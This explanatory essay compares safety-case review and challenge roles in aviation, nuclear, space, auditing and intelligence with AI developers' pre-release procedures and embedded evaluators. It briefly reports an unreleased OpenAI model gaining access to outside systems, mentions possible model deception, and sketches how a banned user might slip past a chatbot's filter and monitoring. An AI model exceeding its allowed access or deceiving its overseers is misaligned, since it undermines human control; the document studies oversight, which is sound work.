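Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The safety case therefore became a matter of paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for gaps in its safety.

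Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because if a defect causes a fatal fire only once in several decades, an unsafe fleet can easily have the same clean record as a safe one. The first 20 years of service also provided no evidence about the permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, which was added later, in the last of the three design changes. By the early 2000s the aircraft were older and the RAF was using them more heavily. An AI company that relies on the harmless record of its earlier models makes a similar inference and needs to ask what has changed since.

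The safety case did list the fire hazard from the hot duct. But BAE Systems had left it "open" and "unclassified", as it had 40% and 30% of all the hazards respectively. Three checks should have caught this:

- **The customer.** The ministry's Nimrod team gave the project to a fairly junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed them off. It later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".
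- **The independent adviser.** QinetiQ, a defence technology company, never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed person to the crucial handover meeting. It signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
- **The safety auditor.** The ministry's team was supposed to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case, but never properly did so.

Confirmation bias fits the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, but it explains only part of the failure. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards were still open. The ministry was also going through years of cuts and reorganisation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident.

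Anyone who had read the Nimrod reports and asked why so many hazards were open would have had good reason to refuse approval. The case is therefore a poor example of a subtle bias that only a gifted sceptic could have overcome. It is also a warning against relying on a named person, because the work was not done even though Haddon-Cave could later identify eight people at the three organisations who were primarily responsible for the failures.

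The people best placed to object to the Nimrod safety case had no part in it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped with the safety case, and very few knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

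### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem extends beyond one badly run project. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always produce an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is, and that those who set out to prove it safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is. Leveson concludes that assessors should try to show that a system is unsafe, and that regulators should not certify it on the basis of an argument for safety.

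The objection applies to reviewers as well as authors. According to Andrew Rae's summary in *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers, Leveson believes a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting it, when the regulator should act as their adversary.

Leveson's alternative is a method of hazard analysis called STPA. The analyst first draws a diagram of what controls what, including people and organisations. They then work out which limits on the system's behaviour would prevent an accident, and finally look for ways the system could break those limits. For a chatbot, an analyst might ask how a dangerous user could avoid a ban even though the filter, the alarm and the monitoring staff all worked as intended. One answer is that the alarm reaches the staff after the user has collected the instructions.

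According to the slides, assessors who were not advocates for a new American missile defence system used the method to look for ways the system could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from missing cases in the software or unusual timing.

This is close to what a named challenger would do, and it changed a real decision. However, the account comes from the method's inventor, and it does not establish how likely the scenarios were or how much of the success came from the assessors' independence rather than their technique.

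### How defenders of safety cases reply

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British safety case regime for offshore oil and gas, responds to Leveson's 2011 paper on safety cases. He accepts that confirmation bias matters and thinks this is exactly why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the safety case. He thinks Leveson paid too little attention to the regulator and too much to the Nimrod safety case, which was seriously flawed.

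This defence relies on a strong outsider reading the case, but most reviewers at AI companies are the author's colleagues. The defence therefore supports external review even more than it supports assigning a challenger.

Other engineers doubt that the bias is as strong as Leveson believes. One is White, who has written several safety cases. In another email discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), White accepts that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but points out that an author can claim only what the evidence supports. This is true of an honest author's individual claims, but it does not help with evidence that nobody collected.

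In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. Some companies present the same case for the same equipment to safety case regulators and to civil aviation authorities, which approve aircraft under a different system. Ladkin sees no difference in how the assessors approach it. His experience makes this testimony useful, but an informal impression is a weak way to detect bias. Most of the forensic examiners in the earlier survey also believed they were immune to bias.

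Leveson's own remedy, following a required process, has a weakness too. In a 2014 message, Leveson argued that it is not subject to confirmation bias because nobody has to select which information to give the regulator. That seems too strong, because someone carrying out a hazard analysis still has to decide which scenarios are plausible and when the list is long enough. Wilkinson similarly points out that prescriptive rules contain their own hidden claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

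Some defenders have accepted the criticism and changed the method. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes that the author stop after each layer of the argument to look for challenges to it. In one example, a safety case for an insulin pump begins with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The next layer divides this into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, which are the hazards listed in the pump's hazard log. Before adding more detail, the author looks for problems with that layer, such as a hazard missing from the log. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times during development.

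Hawkins's process would let objections affect the design. But the person who writes the safety case also makes most of the challenges, so they might overlook the same things twice. Haddon-Cave's speech cites a warning about this from Tim Kelly, who developed much of the modern method. Kelly warned that writing a safety case and challenging one require different skills, and that the skills for challenging are too often missing.

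The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. The name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after the review, still refers to safety cases in its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, which has a chapter on their common pitfalls.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

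Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, concluded that the evidence for their value is poor, although all three work on the method themselves. The main review of safety cases relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and his colleagues reject some criticisms, such as the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

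Accident statistics have not settled whether safety cases make industries safer. Leveson's 2011 paper stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that the paper gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. But the data Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot show whether the regime made the North Sea safer.

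The most direct evidence in Wilkinson's reply is a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in a structured way before writing a safety case. Views were mixed on whether the rules had improved safety culture. Because Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, the study is better evidence that people learned from the exercise than that it reduced deaths.

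Habli and colleagues suggest comparing safety cases with other uses of the same money and effort, because nobody has ever been required to prove that most safety activities work. It is fair to judge a named challenger the same way. A company with two months of an expert's time could use it to search for disconfirming evidence, run more safety tests or improve monitoring after release. None of the evidence from other industries includes this comparison.

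### Four standing challenge roles

Several fields have made challenge a permanent job. The roles differ most in how much power they give the challenger over the decision.

| | Who holds the role | Power | When they enter | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK nuclear safety** | Specialists outside the operating line, and a safety committee with an independent member | Can take concerns to the top and advise a halt | Before major changes and during operation | No repeat of the 1957 Windscale fire, but some serious lapses |
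| **NASA technical authority** | Chief engineer and designated experts | Controls technical requirements and exceptions to them | From design to launch | No further shuttle losses; in 2006 NASA's head overruled two objectors |
| **US audit quality reviewer** | One senior auditor, identified in the audit file | Can block the audit report | Before the firm issues the report | Inspectors still find many deficient audits |
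| **Israeli devil's-advocate unit** | A small team of intelligence officers | Sends papers straight to decision-makers, with no veto | At any time | Did not prevent the surprise of October 2023 |

#### Nuclear safety in the UK

In independent nuclear safety assessment, specialists who did not write a safety case check it before the operator acts on it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) sets out the regulator's expectations for this work. Challengers should have no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in developing the idea. They need enough expertise to question the reasoning. They should report to people who are not responsible for delivering the result, and the board should follow up their concerns until someone has dealt with them.

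Each operator must also have a nuclear safety committee, which cannot meet without at least one member who is independent of the operator's operations. ONR expects the people who provide independent challenge to be able to raise concerns at the top of the organisation and, if necessary, to advise managers to halt work. Advice is weaker than a veto, but managers who ignore it also have to deal with ONR, whose inspectors check whether the challenge works in practice.

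Britain has had no reactor accident as serious as the Windscale fire since 1957, but better reactor designs, training and regulation could explain this without internal challengers. Having internal challengers has also failed to prevent some serious lapses. In 2005, staff at the Sellafield site discovered that about 83,000 litres of dissolved nuclear fuel had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed cell over several months. The company's inquiry attributed this partly to a belief that such a new plant would not leak. The cell contained the liquid and nobody was hurt.

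#### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The accident investigation board found that engineers worried about the wing had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

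The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and managers would need its approval for any exception. NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to named experts. Within a few years, the agency had replaced this with a broader system of technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who could take disagreements to the head of NASA.

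In June 2006, before the second flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch because foam could still break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well.

The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, any more than earlier flights had shown that the foam was harmless. The objections still had some value, even though they did not stop the launch. Everyone knew who objected and why, the person accountable for the decision made it, and there was a plan in case the objectors were right. An AI company could treat an overruled challenger similarly, although it might have no fallback like the space station once a dangerous model was public.

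The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8% per flight. Without any improvement on that rate, it would still have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

The board had taken the US Navy's submarine programmes as one of its models, and their record is better. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of these losses, USS Thresher, it created SUBSAFE, a safety programme in which the manager of a submarine programme cannot overrule the separate technical and safety authorities. It has since lost one submarine, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Leveson considers SUBSAFE a better model than the safety case. Wilkinson replies that SUBSAFE covers a fairly uniform fleet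 under one organisation, so it may not suit an industry with many companies and designs. Few companies develop frontier AI, but each new model can differ from the last in ways nobody fully understands.

#### Quality reviewers in US auditing

Auditing comes closest to the proposed rule. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires an engagement quality reviewer to examine each audit of a public company under its standard AS 1220. The firm cannot issue its report or let the client use it until the reviewer approves. The reviewer is usually another partner in the same firm, and in most firms cannot have led either of the previous two audits of that client. The audit file must identify the reviewer, the documents reviewed and the date of approval. The PCAOB has punished individual reviewers for careless work.

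Auditing gives a named reviewer a veto and personal liability, but the results are disappointing. In 2023 the regulator's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Reviewers had still approved the deficient audits, though nobody knows how many more would have been deficient without review.

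One likely reason is that the reviewer's task is mainly to discuss important judgements with the audit team and read its documents. The standard does not require the reviewer to search for new evidence that the accounts are wrong. Like the reader of a safety case, the reviewer can therefore miss what the team never looked for. The reviewer also works for a firm that wants to keep the client. The experiments in which auditors concentrated on signs of failure suggest that their training can counter bias, but a second auditor who only reads the file has little chance to use that training.

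#### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning signs but had interpreted them on the fixed assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could neutralise Israel's air force. In response, the intelligence directorate created a small unit to argue against its own assessments. People often call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

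Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper on Israel's intelligence reforms. The design he described is close to an ideal devil's advocate. The unit's officers were experienced and respected by their colleagues. They criticised the directorate's reports, wrote papers arguing for other conclusions, and explored threats that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

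The unit did not prevent another surprise attack on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli intelligence officers had mostly assumed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. Israeli newspapers later reported that the head of the unit had circulated papers questioning this assumption in the weeks before the attack. If the reports are accurate, the head of the unit challenged the assumption as assigned, but this did not change the outcome.

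The experiments suggest that people take a sincere objector more seriously than an assigned one, but sincere dissent also failed in this case. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched a plan for a large attack, which Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. According to *The New York Times*, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

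The unit may have been useful despite one notorious failure. Its papers are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot count how often it was right or raised false alarms, or tell whether it prevented other mistakes. But readers who know that a unit must always argue the opposite are likely to discount its papers, including important ones.

### How far to trust these records

Most of this evidence comes from investigations of disasters. Investigators find that an organisation's reviewers asked too few questions, and they recommend better challenge. They seldom examine organisations where reviewers were equally passive and no disaster followed. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, yet most of the systems those cases covered had no fatal accidents. Weak review is evidently much more common than disaster, so finding it after a disaster does not show how much it added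 to the risk.

Hindsight makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. The Nimrod's fire hazard was one of many open hazards, and Israeli intelligence receives many warnings about attacks that never come. This excuses a reviewer who investigated the wrong hazard, but hardly excuses one who signed without reading.

Successes are also harder to see than failures. If a challenger persuades a company to fix a fault before release, there is no accident to investigate and perhaps no public record. The missile defence assessment is unusual because it had a visible effect, a six-month delay, but nobody can say whether that delay prevented an accidental launch. The published record therefore probably makes challengers look less useful than they are, while claims of success from people who ran the programmes may make them look more useful than they are.

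Organisations make many reforms at once after a disaster, which makes it almost impossible to isolate the effect of one role. Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations and the government accepted nearly all of them, according to the UK Judiciary's *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*. DE&S, the British military's procurement organisation, considers the new Military Aviation Authority one of the most significant results. The RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in 2010, a few months after the review, so the aircraft's later record cannot show whether a better safety case would have helped. NASA reorganised its engineers at the same time as it changed the fuel tank, inspected shuttles in orbit and made rescue plans.

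For these reasons, the cases are better evidence of how a challenge role can fail than of how much a good one reduces risk. One case is enough to show that an independent adviser can sign without reading, or that an accurate warning can reach the right people and have no effect.

### What the more promising examples share

The missile defence assessment, SUBSAFE and the British nuclear arrangements look the most promising, though only the first provides direct evidence of what challengers found. In all three, the people raising objections are not responsible for the schedule. NASA's investigators wanted the same separation. Separation is not sufficient, because QinetiQ was formally independent and still was not an effective challenger. But none of these cases is a good example of a challenger who succeeded while reporting to the manager responsible for delivery.

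Someone also has to respond to the objection. SUBSAFE's technical authority can withhold approval, and a British nuclear challenger can go to the board, under a regulator's oversight. Israel's unit could send its papers to any important decision-maker, but its readers were free to do nothing. A challenger may not need a full veto, since Scolese and O'Connor forced an explicit decision without one. A veto would also let one person block a safe release, which a company is unlikely to accept.

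The power to block a decision does little good unless the challenger also searches for evidence against it. The audit reviewer has a veto but mostly reads what the audit team has already written, whereas the missile defence assessors searched for accidents that nobody had described. The auditors and the Israeli officers show two ways the proposed rule could fall short. A company could let its challenger stop a release but provide no means of investigating the model, or it could pay for an excellent investigation that executives may ignore.

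The more promising roles also begin well before final approval. SUBSAFE covers design, construction and maintenance, and ONR expects challenge to be part of routine business. Starting early matters because critical systems tend to fail through gaps in their requirements. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that it met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its designers failed to address the consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

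If AI systems fail in a similar way, a challenger should spend less time confirming that the filter passed its tests and more time looking for dangers that the tests left out. The challenger could start by asking staff who monitor accounts or have used the model for months. They may know things that the safety reviewers don't, just as the Nimrod's aircrew and mechanics knew things about the aircraft that never reached the people who wrote its safety case.

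## What AI developers' written procedures require

The leading AI developers publish rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but none appears to require a named person to search for evidence against release before executives approve it. Several have adopted part of the idea. Anthropic collects criticism of its risk reports and passes it to its board, OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include a dissenting report, and Google DeepMind releases certain models only after an internal body has accepted the safety case.

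Most of the oversight in these rules is meant to get a company to follow its policy, rather than to search for disconfirming evidence, and a company can follow every step of its policy and still be wrong about the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability as one element the policies share, meaning internal and external oversight to encourage a company to carry out its policy adequately.

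### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then collects internal feedback, which should focus on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence.

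The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board.

Directors therefore receive the criticism itself, which is better than an executive's summary of it. However, the policy doesn't specify who must give feedback, how long they should have, or whether people who helped write the draft are eligible. The chief executive and the officer don't have to answer each objection. The company could follow the procedure even if the only feedback came from two busy colleagues who had an afternoon to read the report.

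Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", for example by testing for dangerous abilities, and to share what it finds. This is the nearest of its promises to a search for disconfirming evidence, because it covers new investigation as well as comments on a draft. But Anthropic makes the promise as a company, so no individual has to keep it. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers procedures, and a promise of "significant effort" specifies little about procedure.

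The bigger difficulty is timing, because Risk Reports do not accompany each release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy describes the feedback procedure only for the full reports. Anthropic could therefore release a model with the officer's approval and receive the structured criticism months later.

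Anthropic chose the slower schedule because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. Requiring a challenger's search for every release could cause the same problem unless the company allowed enough time for it.

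Some pre-deployment reviews are very short. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before staff began using an early version widely. In a day, a reviewer can run existing tests and read the results, but can hardly design a test for a danger that nobody has considered.

Employees outside the review can object too. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and other staff with normal clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. With so many readers, someone may well notice a gap, but they may also assume that someone else has already raised it. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. This channel is less obviously useful to an employee who only thinks the evidence is weak,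 because a weak argument is not a breach.

### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

In January 2024, the researcher Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose task was to try to prove that the company's alignment techniques would not work. People who apply for such a job probably have real doubts about those techniques, so the team may come closer to authentic dissent than an assigned devil's advocate would.

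The team tried out the role of challenger in 2025 by reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) published the report with the team's review, written by Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger, and another by METR, as a trial of a possible future accountability process. The report's writers largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. Anthropic published the disagreements unresolved rather than delay the report until everyone agreed.

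This is a good way to handle dissent, because readers can see the objections in the reviewers' own words. But Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, after releasing Opus 4 in May, and stated that no decision under its policy depended on the report. The pilot therefore shows that the company can produce and publish an internal challenge, but not that one can affect a release.

Version 3.4 of the policy never mentions the team. Anthropic has continued to involve it, and in April 2026 gave it the passages removed from the public version of a risk update on Mythos Preview. This appears to be a custom rather than a requirement, so Anthropic could skip the team's review without breaking the policy if the team were overstretched before a launch.

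The team's mandate also covers only part of a safety case. The team could question a claim that the model has no hidden goals, but someone with other expertise would need to question a claim that a filter blocks requests about chemical weapons.

### A review by Claude

For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave part of the challenger's job to a version of Claude called Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that the model had a conflict of interest because it was a Claude model.

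The best feature of this arrangement is Claude's access to staff messages, which let it compare the draft with what staff had told each other. An audit reviewer could not do this. Claude could also read far more in 24 minutes than a person could. But it was looking for evidence that the company already had. If nobody had tested the chatbot's filter in Portuguese, Claude would have found no message about the results.

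Claude may also share the weaknesses of the models it assesses, including any tendency to deceive. The exercise seems useful alongside a human challenger but a poor replacement for one. The policy does not require Anthropic to repeat the exercise.

### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models, so the requirement could soon apply.

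Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

The terms for external review are strong in some respects. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They must know how safety tests can mislead, and they can publish their disagreements. However, they receive the report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and trust see the report. Until then, even a highly critical review would come after the main decision.

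At least one outside reviewer has already disagreed with a developer in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here, since a company could use that argument to justify almost any release. But the added approvers would still depend on others to find the evidence against the release.

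### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, makes recommendations to executives. The group's job is to weigh the evidence, and no member is separately assigned to build a case against release.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice, which is more than most companies can show. But directors see a model late and don't work on it closely, so they need someone else to find the problem.

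OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements. OpenAI must document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. This has some of the benefit of considering the opposite, because someone has to imagine the conclusion failing. But the wording suggests later changes, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. A writer could easily leave out a flaw that was there from the start, such as a language in which the model wasn't tested.

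The framework allows but does not require OpenAI to consult outside experts, including to advise the Safety Advisory Group on a proposed release. The written justification should reflect experts' recommendations "as available and appropriate". A company that expected unwelcome advice could therefore decide not to seek any.

Two of OpenAI's practices for interpreting test results protect against false reassurance. When the company could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, it has treated the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence. It also assumes that a model can do at least as much as a single round of testing shows.

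On the other hand, a good score on some of OpenAI's automated tests can help to clear a model, while an alarming score does not establish that the model is dangerous. After an alarming score, OpenAI considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts. This saves effort if the tests rarely miss a dangerous model. If they often do, the company will examine false alarms carefully and overlook false reassurances, which is the pattern that biased stopping produces. A challenger could usefully give a few of the reassuring results the same scrutiny.

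The ordinary procedure can still produce unwelcome answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that the company first thought its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and concluded after more testing that it had. The company did not need a named challenger to reach that finding. However, the finding led to stronger safeguards and did not rule out release, so staff could accept it and still launch the model.

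### Dissent in training and at later stages

OpenAI's September guidelines contain the most explicit provision for dissent, but they apply to training. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called the guidelines early and expected them to change. A dissenting report at this stage can still affect how the company trains the model.

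In November, OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If each review included a dissenting report by a named person, OpenAI would have adopted most of the proposed rule. It would still have to decide who receives the report and what happens if executives disagree with it.

These procedures are changing quickly. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting its safety rules. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a significant delay, but it came after an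 incident, whereas a challenger is meant to provide grounds for delay before one happens.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lets its reviewers delay a release. A model needs a safety case if it reaches a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the case adequate. It also applies such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

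The framework does not specify who performs this function. An earlier version, from February 2025, mentioned several internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads. Council members are senior enough to stop a release, but they judge the case that a safety team brings them, and the framework does not assign anyone to build a counter-case. Outsiders did make detailed criticisms of DeepMind's safety case on scheming, which showed that the company was willing to accept such scrutiny, but the framework does not require it for a release.

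Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* has a similar gap. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment of remaining risk, and reviewers from other disciplines join them "as needed". Leaders can then approve the model, request more tests or require more safeguards. People from other disciplines are a good source of unfamiliar objections, but the company can decide not to involve them.

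xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closer to naming individuals. In its August 2025 framework, it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each of several dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A risk owner has to reduce the danger, so that person would be a poor choice to challenge the claim that the company has reduced it enough. Mowshowitz also recalls Musk's explanation that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. When everyone is responsible, it is hard to say who should have found a particular flaw.

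The table compares the roles.

| Company | Who challenges | Named person? | Required or customary | Power to delay | Does dissent reach the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Staff who comment on Risk Reports | No | Required | No; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Yes, with the report |
| **Anthropic** | Alignment Stress-Testing team | Two people wrote the 2025 review | Customary | None in the policy | If it forms part of the internal feedback |
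| **OpenAI, release** | Safety Advisory Group | No | Required | Only recommends, but a board committee can delay | The committee oversees decisions; no clear duty to forward dissent |
| **OpenAI, training** | Another team member, in a dissenting report | Unclear | Early guideline | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Google DeepMind** | Internal governance body | No | Required at critical capability levels | Yes | Unclear |
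| **Meta** | Reviewers from other disciplines | No | As needed | Leaders can withhold approval | Unclear |
| **xAI** | No separate challenger | Risk owners, for managing risks | Intended | Unclear | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's reviewers have the clearest power to stop a release, and Anthropic gives internal critics the clearest route to the board. No company in the table provides both and also requires someone to search for disconfirming evidence.

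### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators could do much of what a named challenger would do, and they would have less to lose from a delayed launch.

Anthropic described its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. That comparison is somewhat generous, because METR's staff have their access by agreement with Anthropic and lack a bank examiner's legal powers.

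OpenAI's terms followed in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four participating organisations are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The terms also include rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

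In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack.

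Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who doubts the safety case could well keep quiet. Von Arx argued that these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". The Nimrod inquiry supports this, since the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no part in its safety case.

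OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI also says it is giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims. A first attempt may reasonably start small, and a company has good reasons to protect its secrets.

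Scope is the harder problem. Suppose an evaluator has agreed to test a chatbot's filter and learns that banned users can open new accounts. If account monitoring is outside the agreed scope, the evaluator may be unable to investigate what could be the most important flaw in the case. A challenger needs to be free to pursue any doubt that arises. Access and a right to publish also do not give evaluators a say in the release. They work mainly by embarrassing the developer, which is more effective when evaluators can publish before the launch.

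### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have led developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these laws' requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy contains promises that go beyond what the laws require. None of these laws appears to require a named person to search for disconfirming evidence before release.

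California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how they use outside assessors. They must also give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This protects people who have already found a problem, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for problems on the directors' behalf.

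New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could notice that a company's reviews were superficial. But a company may release several models between audits, so an audit is more likely to improve the next review than to stop a bad release.

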